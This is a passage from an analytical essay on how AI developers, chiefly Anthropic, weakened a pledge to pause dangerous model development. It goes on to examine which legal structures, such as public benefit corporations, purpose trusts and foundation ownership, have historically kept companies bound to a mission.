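While the developer has a clear lead, it loses some sales by pausing but keeps its position, and its pause delays the most dangerous models everywhere. Once rivals catch up, it could lose customers, staff and its place at the frontier by pausing, so B rises. V falls because the rivals will build the dangerous models anyway. In this example, the developer would keep its promise if only one of these values changed, but rivals catching up changes both.

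The promise could hold if C rose from 3 to 5. C depends on whether people notice the breach and care about it, and the developer can partly influence both. It can write an exception into the promise, which lets it say in a hard case that it kept its word. It can also amend the promise openly before a hard case arrives, which will probably harm the developer less than violating it. If other developers are dropping similar promises, nobody will single it out.

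V combines two factors, and the distinction between them matters a great deal to outsiders. Let V = w × e, where w is how much the developer's leaders care about preventing a catastrophe and e is how much they think a pause would help. The developer starts with w = 10 and e = 0.6, so V is 6. If the leaders decide that a pause would do half as much good, e falls to 0.3 and V to 3. If they instead come to care half as much, w falls to 5 and V is again 3. The developer breaks its promise in both cases, and someone who sees only the broken promise can't tell which change caused it.

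Nothing in the rule strictly constrains the leaders, because V reflects what they want and C is one of their incentives. If a value did constrain them, they would have to keep the promise even when V + C was less than B, and that would require someone else to have some power over the decision.

### Anthropic's pause pledge before 2026

Anthropic published its first RSP in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, and required the company to have a stricter level in place once its models reached certain capabilities. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as saying that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's scaling outstrips its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures.

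The pledge had an exception for rivals' conduct from the start. Williams and Freund, writing for the research organization GovAI, trace how it broadened. Under version 1, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent and AI would help to stop it. Under version 2, from October 2024, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or would soon pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would then also put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

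The second exception required only a competitor with weaker safeguards, which is much more common than the bad actor required by the first. It also applied exactly when B was likely to be high, and it lowered C, because using an exception isn't breaking a promise.

The pledge did affect Anthropic's behavior. In May 2025 the company activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which are mainly meant to stop people with modest resources from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. To meet the standard, Anthropic developed classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous material in what users type and what the model writes. The company took these steps without being sure that its models had crossed the threshold.

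Some smaller evidence also suggests that the staff treated the policy as a rule. After the first year, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and published the lapses it found. These included leaving some basic techniques out of certain evaluations and even finishing another set three days late. Anthropic responded to the late evaluations partly by extending the interval between them from three months to six.

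Anthropic loosened other requirements as well. In March 2025, it withdrew a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below, saying the commitment added needless complexity. On May 14, shortly before it activated ASL-3, it dropped the requirement that ASL-3 security stop sophisticated insiders. The previous version of the policy had made an exception only for insiders working for a state.

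Anthropic said it made the May change because its ASL-3 measures against weapons had to deal with large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, and a few employees capable of stealing the model added little to that danger. This is plausible, but a company that found it couldn't meet the original standard in time would also have relaxed it and then complied with the weaker version.

The 2025 episode is good evidence that the policy changed Anthropic's behavior when B was modest. The company says it put the ASL-3 safeguards in place "at reasonable costs". Keeping the pledge never required it to stop while its rivals continued.

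### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, dropped the company's promise to withhold models until its safeguards reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The company separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and said of those recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

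Anthropic's policy now lists stronger protection for model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, as a recommendation. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. According to Williams and Freund, the earlier policy committed Anthropic to security good enough to stop governments from stealing them. Anthropic also stopped specifying safeguards two levels ahead. It no longer promises that, once a model can do an entry-level researcher's job, it will make a written case that it has dealt with the risks.

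Anthropic kept its existing safeguards: a Responsible Scaling Officer, a way for staff to report violations anonymously, and a yearly outside check on whether it followed its procedures.

It added a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports. The roadmap sets public goals, which Anthropic calls ambitious but not "hard commitments". In each Risk Report, due every three to six months, Anthropic assesses the overall danger from its models and explains why it is going ahead. If the explanation depends heavily on other developers' models being dangerous too, the board and the trust must both approve the report. Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match any rival's better safeguard that it could adopt at similar cost, but did not promise to delay a model until it had done so.

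Before the rewrite, as Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic started with strong future safeguards and could lower them if rivals didn't have similar ones. It now starts with weaker ones and will raise them if it has a clear lead or its rivals do the same. The two arrangements might often lead to the same safeguards if Anthropic had perfect information about its rivals. But Anthropic admits that in many cases it won't know enough to tell whether one of its conditions applies, so uncertainty now favors going without the extra safeguards instead of keeping them.

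Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Version 3.1, in April, stated explicitly that the company may pause whenever it sees fit, which it could already do. Version 3.2 did more by letting the trust demand an outside review of a Risk Report and veto the choice of reviewer. Version 3.3 redefined the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. In version 3.4, Anthropic promised to disclose every redaction in its public reports, as it had already done in the previous one, but stopped promising the complete report to all staff with ordinary clearance. At least 200 employees must now receive it, and the rest get a version with minimal redactions.

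None of these versions restored the pledge.

### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic argues that a lone pause would let the least careful developers set the pace. It also says that several of its original hopes had failed. It had expected that a model crossing a threshold would give governments and other companies a clear reason to act, but test results were too ambiguous to persuade anyone. It adds that American politics had turned toward competitiveness and growth, and that some of the safeguards it would eventually need looked impossible for one company. It cites a report in which the think tank RAND judged that security against the most capable governments is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

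Anthropic says it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. Instead, it rewrote the policy before reaching those levels.

Karnofsky gives a fuller defense in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and it had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. Karnofsky concedes that people could easily have got the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". He also says that getting a company to pause on its own was never a core goal of the policy, but he calls the move away from an implied promise to pause the biggest change in the new version.

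Another part of the defense is that the old policy was meant to reveal danger but could have discouraged people from being honest about it. If crossing a threshold means a ruinously expensive upgrade or a halt, the people who decide whether a model has crossed it have a reason to say it hasn't.

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the rewrite but grew more favorable as they studied it. They compare three options Anthropic had. It could have kept the pledge and paused, which by its own account would have left it unable to do useful safety research. It could have kept the pledge and used the exception when the time came, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little to the danger. Or it could drop the pledge and explain why, which they think was the best option.

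They do see a loss, because a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic thought the danger was serious, and might have prompted governments to act. Reporting that the risk is unacceptable while carrying on won't have the same effect. They also note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and mostly grades its own progress, and they worry that other companies will copy the retreat without the added disclosure. Under the rule, such copying would lower C for everyone.

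Other critics call it a broken promise, including PC Gamer, whose headline says that Anthropic ditched its "defining safety promise". One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* complains more specifically that Anthropic's employees, in conversations over several years, had not described their policy as depending on what every other company did. The commenter does not object to earlier writing that openly recommended escape clauses for such promises.

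Whether Anthropic broke its pledge depends on how the pledge is read. By the text of version 2, it probably didn't, since both exceptions and amendments were allowed. But Williams and Freund note that many people took the pledge as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. The company also benefited from this stronger reading. A researcher who turned down another job because of the pledge presumably expected Anthropic to stop, and would have been less impressed by a pledge to stop only if others did too. Anthropic can't return this benefit, which corresponds to the benefit of being believed in Kydland and Prescott's equation.

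Some of Anthropic's reasons for changing its commitments go beyond time inconsistency, though. The government in the flood plain example learns nothing new between promising not to build dams and building them, whereas Anthropic says it learned that tests are ambiguous and that governments are slow to act. Even a planner whose aims stay the same may sensibly change a plan because of new information. Competition is harder to count as new information, because Anthropic's 2024 policy already included an exception in case rivals were less careful.

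### What other developers promise about rivals

Like Anthropic, OpenAI makes its safeguards depend on its competitors. Its April 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the company lower its requirements if another developer builds or releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened. It must also publicly acknowledge the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the other developer.

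Google DeepMind was vaguer in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025. It presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said its own adoption of them might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones.

| Policy | What rivals have to do | What the developer may or must do in response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | One scales so recklessly that global catastrophe is imminent | May loosen its restrictions |
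| Anthropic, 2024 | One reaches a threshold without equivalent safeguards | May lower its safeguards, and presses for regulation |
| OpenAI, 2025 | One builds or releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards | May lower its safeguards, but must say so and stay above the rival |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Others don't adopt similar safeguards | May not adopt its own |
| Anthropic, 2026 | All those at the frontier can show that they have contained the risk | Must match or exceed them, and delay its models until it can |

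Suppose three developers have safeguards that score 8 out of 10, and a fourth releases an equally capable model with safeguards that score 2. Under Anthropic's 2024 exception or Google DeepMind's clause, the fourth developer's carelessness could free the other three from their commitments, and neither text sets a minimum for how far they could lower their safeguards. OpenAI's clause does, since the company must stay above 2. That minimum is low, so the strength of the clause depends mostly on its condition about overall risk, and OpenAI judges for itself whether it meets that condition.

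Anthropic's 2026 clause works in the other direction, but only if all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards. If every developer adopted it, strong safeguards everywhere would be stable, because any company that fell behind would have to delay its models. Weak safeguards everywhere would be stable too, because the clause wouldn't require any company to strengthen its safeguards first.

These clauses all refer to rivals but give them no say in whether a company keeps its commitments. OpenAI can't hold Anthropic to its promise, and either company can change its own without the other's consent. Laws can provide the missing outside constraint by applying the same requirement to every developer at once.

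### What Anthropic did after dropping the pledge

For most of 2026, Anthropic argued that it shouldn't pause alone. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reported that in June the company said a pause by one developer would mostly hand leadership to whoever kept going. Quartz (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that even under an agreement "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous", because training runs are easy to hide.

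By September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he committed the company to giving outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have. He wrote that limiting the pace of progress would require companies to coordinate, which would let developers take time over safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". In effect, he proposed keeping V high by making B small.

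Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold for the point at which AI does enough of the company's research to double the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told American securities regulators on November 10 that it had met this threshold, based on what it expects from future models and not on what it has seen from current ones. The nonprofit evaluator METR had calculated from Anthropic's unredacted August report that progress was already 1.97 times as fast. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking that the company hadn't crossed the threshold by July.

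This supports Karnofsky's point about honesty. Anthropic could have waited for clearer evidence, but it declared the threshold met based on a forecast. Under the new policy, that declaration commits it to ambitious security research, comprehensive records of its AI development and an outside review of its reports, but doesn't require it to halt. We can't know whether Anthropic would have been as forthcoming if it had.

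On November 30, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei disclosed that the company had nonetheless delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. The main reasons were to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how well its behavior matches what its developers intend. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay, and that he called it "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier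 before using it to help improve later ones.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, writes that the inadequacy of the 14-day offer "very nearly makes me speechless". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, is more welcoming. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait throughout the period of fastest progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Lifland also estimates that the six-week training delay would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues, but thinks this figure is slightly too low.

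These estimates concern how much the measures help the world. They don't cover how much Anthropic gives up by taking them, which is what shows how strongly a value constrains the company. A delay could put Anthropic well behind its competitors while making hardly anyone safer. Outsiders don't know how far this delay set Anthropic back, because the company could keep improving its methods and serving customers with its existing models in the meantime.

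### Did the value change, or only a means to it?

Anthropic may have kept the same value and changed only how it acts on it. If so, its leaders would have to care as much about preventing a catastrophe as they did in 2023, but now believe that a lone pause does less to prevent one. They could be mistaken, but they would have to base that belief on evidence they would also have accepted if it had supported a more expensive policy. They would also have to restore the promise once the reason for dropping it no longer applied. Anthropic does commit to this in the current RSP, where it promises to delay its models as needed if it has a clear lead.

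If the value itself changed, Anthropic would now accept more danger for the same commercial gain than it would have in 2023. The argument about rivals would then be an excuse, although the people making it might well believe it.

Some safety measures can help tell these explanations apart, because the argument about rivals doesn't apply to them. A candid report on a model's dangers is just as informative when competitors are careless. Protecting employees who report violations and admitting that a model has crossed a threshold are also just as useful. Anthropic would have had reason to cut back on these measures too if it had come to care less about safety, but if it had only lost faith in pausing unilaterally, it would have kept them and perhaps done more.

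On the whole, Anthropic did more. It introduced the Risk Reports and published one in August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). In March it posted a broader policy for employees who report violations. It finished one of its roadmap goals, an automated system for finding ways past its safeguards against biological weapons, nearly three months early, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). The change in who receives the complete Risk Reports is evidence to the contrary, though Anthropic attributes it to the sensitivity of the material and the company's growth. Most of these measures are also small sacrifices compared with a pause, so they are better evidence that Anthropic still holds the value than that it would act on the value when doing so required a large sacrifice.

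The November delays are stronger evidence. Anthropic gave up time in a close race to work on the security of its model weights, shortly after it became answerable to public shareholders and though its rivals had not agreed to do the same. It could have used its own explanation of why lone pauses fail as an excuse not to delay.

But the delays don't show that the value constrains Anthropic's leaders. Amodei had been publicly calling for a slower pace since September, so the company did what its chief executive wanted. In the rule's terms, V was high that autumn. A successor who valued delay less could apply the same RSP and train the next model on schedule.

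A value can also weaken without anyone caring less about it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic can do more to pull other companies toward better practices if it is in the lead, and admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Staying near the front is supposed to be a means to safety. If the company chooses it whenever it conflicts with another means, such as a pause, the company will act much as if staying near the front were the goal. Its leaders could still sincerely believe that safety came first, because each decision to keep up would have a safety argument behind it.

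Amodei does name a limit. He believes that it is possible to build AI safely, and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The people who would have to stop are the same people who would have to change their minds, and they would have a strong incentive not to. Outsiders can more easily check Anthropic's promise to delay if it has a clear lead, because they can at least compare the models that companies release. A clear lead would also test the value more fairly, since Anthropic could no longer say that a pause would only give the lead to a less careful developer. But American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic may never have a lead that it considers clear.

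## Which legal structures have kept companies to a mission?

Anthropic could drop its pledge to pause because nobody who wanted to keep it had the power to block the change. Company law offers several ways to give someone that power. Most are older than the AI industry, so there is some record of how they work when a mission starts to cost an owner money.

| Device | What it locks | Who can enforce it | Who can undo it |
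|---|---|---|---|
| Public benefit corporation (PBC) | The directors' duty to weigh a public benefit against profit | Shareholders with 2 percent of the shares, or $2 million worth at a listed company if that is less | The board and a majority of the voting shares |
| Nonprofit control | Assets and votes, for a charitable purpose | The state attorney general | The nonprofit's board, usually with the approval of the attorney general or a court |
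| Purpose trust | Shares or votes, for a stated purpose | Whoever the trust agreement names | Whoever the trust agreement names |
| Founder supervoting shares | The founders' control of shareholder votes | The founders | The founders, by selling or converting their shares |
| Staggered board | Most directors' seats, for at least a year | Directors and shareholders, in court | Shareholders who win two elections in a row, or a change to the company's rules |
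| Foundation ownership (Denmark) | A controlling stake in the company | A public authority | The foundation's board, with the authority's consent |

### Founders' votes and staggered boards

Supervoting shares carry more votes than ordinary shares. If a founder's shares have ten votes each and everyone else's have one, the founder can win a majority vote with just over one eleventh of the shares. The founder can then outvote investors who want the company to give its mission less weight. But the founder can also use those votes to drop the mission, or sell the shares.

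Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield kept control of their ice cream company this way after it went public in 1984, according to Fried and Reiter (2026) in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. By 1999 the share price had fallen almost 50 percent from its peak, and in 2000 the company sold itself to the conglomerate Unilever. Vermont law expressly let the directors consider society's interests and the possible benefits of staying independent, so they could have refused the sale, but the law didn't require them to.

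A staggered board elects only some of its directors each year, usually a third, so a buyer has to win two annual elections to get a majority. This structure slows a change of control but doesn't favor any particular mission. The classified advertising site craigslist adopted one in a dispute that became the standard case on whether an ordinary Delaware corporation can put a mission ahead of profit.

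Craig Newmark, who founded craigslist, and Jim Buckmaster, its chief executive, charged for very few ads and thought of the site as a public service. eBay bought 28.4 percent of the company in 2004 and launched a competing American site in 2007. At the time, craigslist elected all three of its directors at once and let shareholders put all their votes behind one candidate. This guarantees a shareholder one director if they hold more than 1/(n + 1) of the shares, where n is the number of seats up for election. With three seats the threshold is a quarter, so eBay could choose a director.

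In January 2008, Newmark and Buckmaster staggered the board so that only one seat came up for election each year. To be sure of winning it, eBay would need more than half the shares. They also issued new shares on terms that cut eBay's stake to 24.9 percent and adopted a poison pill, a plan that would heavily dilute that stake if eBay bought more shares. They said the pill would protect the site's culture after they died.

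In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the Delaware Court of Chancery upheld craigslist's staggered board but canceled the poison pill and the new shares. The judge, William Chandler, accepted that Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster sincerely wanted craigslist to serve its users, but ruled that directors of a for-profit corporation can't use a poison pill to defend a strategy that openly rejects making money for shareholders.

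The ruling didn't make craigslist start charging for most ads. Newmark and Buckmaster still owned more than 70 percent of the company, and eBay sold its stake back to it in 2015. Their ownership protected the mission as long as they held the shares and still believed in it, but the court had denied them a way to protect it from later owners.

### What public benefit status requires

Delaware created the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013, three years after the craigslist ruling. A PBC's directors have to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and the public benefit. The Delaware Code doesn't rank these three or give any of them a minimum weight.

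It also makes the directors' decisions very hard to challenge. A director who is informed and has no conflict of interest satisfies the duty unless the decision is one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Suppose a lab's board releases a model over the objections of its safety testers. A shareholder who sues will probably lose if the directors read the testers' report, had nothing to gain personally, and could give a reason that some sensible person might accept.

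Only shareholders who together own at least 2 percent of the company's shares can bring such a suit. If the company is listed on a national exchange, the threshold is 2 percent or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. Two percent of a lab worth $1 trillion would be $20 billion, but if the lab were listed, shareholders would need only $2 million worth, which many investment funds could meet. The people the mission is supposed to help can't sue, even if the lab's charter names humanity as its beneficiary, because the public benefit doesn't create a duty for directors to them.

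Every two years, a PBC must tell its shareholders how well it has promoted its public benefit. Its board chooses the objectives and the measures of success, and the company doesn't have to publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it. Experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic's arrangements give it wide leeway in measuring whether it benefits society. A lab's charter could reduce this leeway by requiring yearly public reports and the use of an outside standard.

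Delaware has made it easier for a company to stop being a public benefit corporation (PBC). A PBC used to need the votes of two-thirds of its outstanding shares to remove the public benefit from its charter. Delaware repealed that requirement in 2020. Now, as with ordinary charter amendments, the board proposes the change and holders of a majority of the outstanding voting shares must approve it, unless the charter sets a higher threshold.

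Protecting investors from a new mission was at least as important an aim of the original law. An ordinary company needed approval from the holders of 90 percent of its shares to become a PBC, and dissenting shareholders had appraisal rights, which let them demand a fair cash price for their shares. Delaware has since repealed both rules as well.

For more than a decade, courts issued almost no decisions on what directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) owe shareholders in a sale of control, according to Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026). An ordinary Delaware board that sells control must seek the best price for shareholders, a duty called the Revlon rule after a 1986 case. In July 2026, the Delaware Court of Chancery held in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (2026) that the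 rule doesn't apply to PBCs.

The case concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that faced a deadline under its debt terms in early 2025. Two lenders held about a quarter of its stock and $109 million of its debt. They offered new financing that they could convert into shares at a steep discount, which would bring their stake to nearly 85 percent. A committee of independent directors accepted, although other shareholders objected and asked for a vote. Fenwick's *Delaware Court of Chancery Exempts PBC Directors from Revlon Duties* (2026) explains why those shareholders lost. They conceded that the committee had no conflict of interest, and they failed to show that it was uninformed. Their complaint that it should have looked harder for a better deal concerned only their own financial interests. The court left open whether it might examine directors' balancing more closely in another case.

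After this ruling, a PBC's board has more room to turn down a high bid from a buyer who would abandon the mission. The same Associated Press article cites Elon Musk's 2022 takeover of Twitter as an example of how profit and the public good can conflict. Because Twitter was an ordinary corporation, its directors would have found it hard to refuse $44 billion out of concern for public debate. The law would protect a PBC's directors whether they refused such an offer or accepted it, so PBC status helps directors who already care about the mission but does little to constrain those who don't.

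Musk's AI company, xAI, is the clearest case of a developer giving up benefit corporation status. Musk incorporated it in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada, which has its own version of the form. In August 2025, CNBC reported from state records that xAI had ended that status by May 2024, a few months after Musk sued OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its founding mission. Musk controlled xAI, so the status could last only as long as he wanted it to. A company can also drop the status without announcing it, as xAI did, so anyone relying on it would need to check state records periodically.

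### Ben & Jerry's under Unilever

When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's, it agreed to unusually strong protections for the company's social mission. Unilever filled two of the new board's eleven seats, one of them with the chief executive, whom it appointed. The other nine belonged to independent directors who chose their own successors and whom Unilever couldn't remove. These directors had primary responsibility for the social mission and the integrity of the brand, and they could block uses of the trademark that they reasonably judged inconsistent with that integrity. Unilever controlled finance and operations, and kept every power that the agreement didn't expressly give the board.

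For two decades, the two sides settled their disputes in private. The board says that in 2008 it objected to a plan to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, arguing that this would devastate the local economy, and that Unilever backed down. If so, the value constrained Unilever, whose wishes and incentives favored closing the factory. But this account comes from the board's later lawsuit, and Unilever may have had other reasons for backing down.

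In May 2021, the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's apparently decided that selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank was inconsistent with the integrity of the brand. That July, the company announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Against the board's wishes, the chief executive added a sentence to the announcement saying that the company would stay in Israel through a different arrangement. He could do this because the staff who ran the website reported to him. The directors had to send their own version to NBC.

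At least half a dozen American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Unilever's market value quickly fell by almost $10 billion, although it had also released disappointing results around then. In June 2022, Unilever gave the licensee everything he needed to sell Ben & Jerry's permanently in Israel and the occupied territories. Ben & Jerry's directors sued, and Unilever settled that December, agreeing to make two payments of $2.5 million for human rights groups and to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers. In 2024 the directors sued again, claiming that Unilever had broken the settlement and censored Ben & Jerry's statements about Gaza. Unilever denied the claims.

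Unilever spun off its ice cream brands in December 2025 as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Around the same time, new bylaws limited Ben & Jerry's independent directors to nine years, including years already served, which removed the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned when Magnum required them to sign its code of conduct, leaving only the two directors appointed by the owner.

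A federal judge dismissed most of the directors' lawsuit on August 21, 2026. The judge found that the agreement listed all of the board's powers and that they "do not include the right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's" (Inklebarger, 2026, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*). The directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules and sue on their own behalf over missed payments (Stempel, 2026, *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*).

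Days later, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and signaled that it would replace the foundation that distributes its donations. In *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch* (Wells-Spackman, 2026), Cohen said the company had added the directors improperly, while a spokesperson said the appointments followed the merger agreement. The existing foundation lost its funding in 2025 and plans to suspend operations on December 31 unless it wins in court, according to *Ben & Jerry's Foundation suspends operations after funding cutoff by Unilever/Magnum* (Vermont Business Magazine, 2026).

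*The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns* (Brady, 2026) reports that the company's sales have grown 9 percent so far in 2026. The chief executive, Jochanan Senf, still speaks publicly about democracy and wants to measure whether the company's farmers are better off. Ben & Jerry's therefore still has some kind of social mission, but its owner now has much more influence over what that mission includes.

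Fried and Reiter call the arrangement a spectacular failure because the independent directors hurt investors and got the opposite of what they wanted in Israel. They use it to warn against "self-appointed mission guardians" at AI companies. Fried served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. Their account of how the boycott backfired is convincing, but given the poor results, it is harder to blame the directors for all of Unilever's losses. They also leave out whatever the board achieved in its first twenty years.

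The history also supports a different explanation, that the directors had too little power to do their job. They were responsible for the mission but had no control over the staff, the budget or the chief executive, and no right to sue on the company's behalf. *Social Mission Impossible*, a 2024 law review article, argues that the main danger is the parent's position as sole shareholder, and that a parent company should owe a purpose-driven subsidiary duties much like a trustee's. PBC status wouldn't solve this, because if one parent owns all the shares, nobody else has the 2 percent needed to sue.

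### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google's control

DeepMind, a London AI lab, tried to get this sort of protection after selling itself to Google in 2014. Google reportedly promised at the sale that DeepMind's technology would never serve military or surveillance purposes. DeepMind's founders then spent years negotiating for more independence. They thought a single company shouldn't control the most powerful AI, and they proposed, among other things, a legal structure like a nonprofit's. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks without granting the independence they wanted.

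DeepMind had little to bargain with. Google owned the lab and paid for its research, and the lab had lost more than £450 million in each of 2018 and 2019. Ben & Jerry's got its independent board because Unilever needed an agreement to buy the company. By the time DeepMind asked for something similar, the only threat its founders could make was to leave.

Google merged DeepMind with another of its AI research groups in 2023. In February 2025, Google dropped a public pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's cofounder and chief executive, co-wrote the post explaining the change. An independent DeepMind might have kept the pledge, but Hassabis might still have been running it and might still have changed his mind. A different structure would have protected the pledge only if it had given someone else the power to overrule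 him.

### Nonprofits and purpose trusts

A nonprofit that owns a controlling stake in a company has to use that stake for its charitable purpose, and the state attorney general can go to court if it doesn't. OpenAI's settlement with the attorneys general of Delaware and California was based on this power.

The attempted sale of the chocolate maker Hershey shows how an attorney general may use the power to oversee a charitable trust. Hershey is controlled by a trust that supports a school for children in need. In 2002, the trustees decided to sell the company so that the school's money would depend less on one business, and Wrigley offered about $12.5 billion. Local people feared the town would lose jobs. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, asked a court to stop the sale. The court temporarily blocked it, and the trustees gave up. The legal scholars Jonathan Klick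 and Robert Sitkoff later estimated that abandoning the sale cost the trust about $850 million. The case showed that the state could stop a sale, but it is doubtful that the attorney general was protecting the trust's purpose of educating children.

In an ordinary trust, the beneficiaries can sue trustees who neglect them. A purpose trust serves a goal and has no beneficiaries, so its founders have to decide who else can enforce it. Morley, Berger and Simmerman helped design Anthropic's trust as its outside lawyers. They explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the company can enforce the trust agreement, and so can groups of shareholders who have held enough of its stock for long enough. These shareholders may quickly notice trustees who exceed their powers, but they have less reason to complain about trustees who are too timid.

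The clothing company Patagonia avoids that problem. In 2022, its founder's family put all the voting shares in a purpose trust. Fried and Reiter point out that Patagonia has no outside investors, so nobody is pressing the trustees for a higher return. A leading AI developer can hardly copy this, since it needs to raise many billions of dollars.

### Foundation-owned companies in Denmark

Denmark has the best evidence on what happens when a body with a stated purpose controls a company for decades. More than a thousand foundations there own businesses, and some control the country's largest companies, including Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg. The founder gives the foundation a controlling stake and can't take it back. The board runs the foundation under a charter and needs a public authority's consent to change the foundation's purpose.

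*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), by the economist Steen Thomsen and three coauthors, found that Danish foundation-owned companies changed owners and managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than other companies. According to a widely quoted figure from this research, foundation-owned companies have about a 60 percent chance of surviving for 40 years, compared with about 10 percent for others.

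Foundation ownership doesn't seem to hurt a company's performance. Thomsen and Caspar Rose found in 2004 that foundation-owned companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange did about as well as other listed companies. Henry Hansmann and Thomsen later studied 113 foundation-owned companies from 2003 to 2008 and found better performance where the foundation's board kept more distance from the company's managers, for example by having fewer people serve in both organizations.

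These comparisons have a serious selection problem. Founders generally give a foundation a company that is already profitable and well established, and such a company might have lasted longer under any owner. A conventional company may also disappear from the data because a competitor bought it at a good price, which isn't a failure, while a foundation may be unable or unwilling to sell. Statistical controls for age, size and industry help, but they can't capture everything the founder knew about the company when deciding to give it away.

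A company's survival also doesn't show that its mission survived. Many Danish foundations exist partly to help the company they own prosper. Fried and Reiter note that the missions of Novo Nordisk's controlling foundation and Hershey's trust are closely aligned with investors' interests. In late 2025, Novo Nordisk's foundation fell out with the company's board, and the chair and six other independent directors left. The foundation was acting on behalf of the business. It wanted faster changes after the company had lost ground in the American market for obesity drugs. The Danish record shows that a foundation can keep control of a company for generations, but there is less evidence that it would use that control to make the company give up a large profit.

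### When the purpose is wrong

Even a legal structure that keeps an organization to its mission may be protecting a mistake. Stephen Girard, a Philadelphia banker who died in 1831, left money for a school for poor white orphan boys. Because its trustees stayed faithful to his purpose, the school admitted no Black students until 1968, after years of lawsuits.

An AI developer could permanently commit to a rule that later proves harmful. OpenAI's founders announced in 2015 that they would strongly encourage their researchers to publish their work. If they had made publishing a permanent requirement, the company might now have to release methods that help people build weapons. Founders who lock in a safety rule run the same risk, because they are guessing about models that nobody has built yet.

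Entrenchment also gives power to whoever interprets the purpose. Ben & Jerry's articles of incorporation call its social mission "progressive" and "nonpartisan". The independent directors thought the mission required them to end sales in the West Bank. Fried and Reiter think it didn't, because the mission had historically concerned matters such as sustainability and charity, and because taking sides in the conflict was partisan. Both readings are possible, and the directors' reading counted because they held the board seats. A purpose such as benefiting humanity leaves far more room for interpretation than Ben & Jerry's mission. Trustees could sincerely use it to justify stopping all new models or releasing them as quickly as possible.

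These are good reasons not to make a purpose permanent, but a company can slow change without ruling it out. Suppose a lab's charter lets it weaken a safety rule only after two years' public notice. If a competitor is a few months ahead, giving notice won't help the lab catch up, so competitive pressure, the usual reason such promises are broken, has much less effect. Legislators and staff who relied on the rule would also have time to respond. But two years is a very long time in AI, and some rules will turn out to be harmful before then. The lab could let new safeguards take effect at once and delay only their removal, although people will sometimes disagree about which change is safer.

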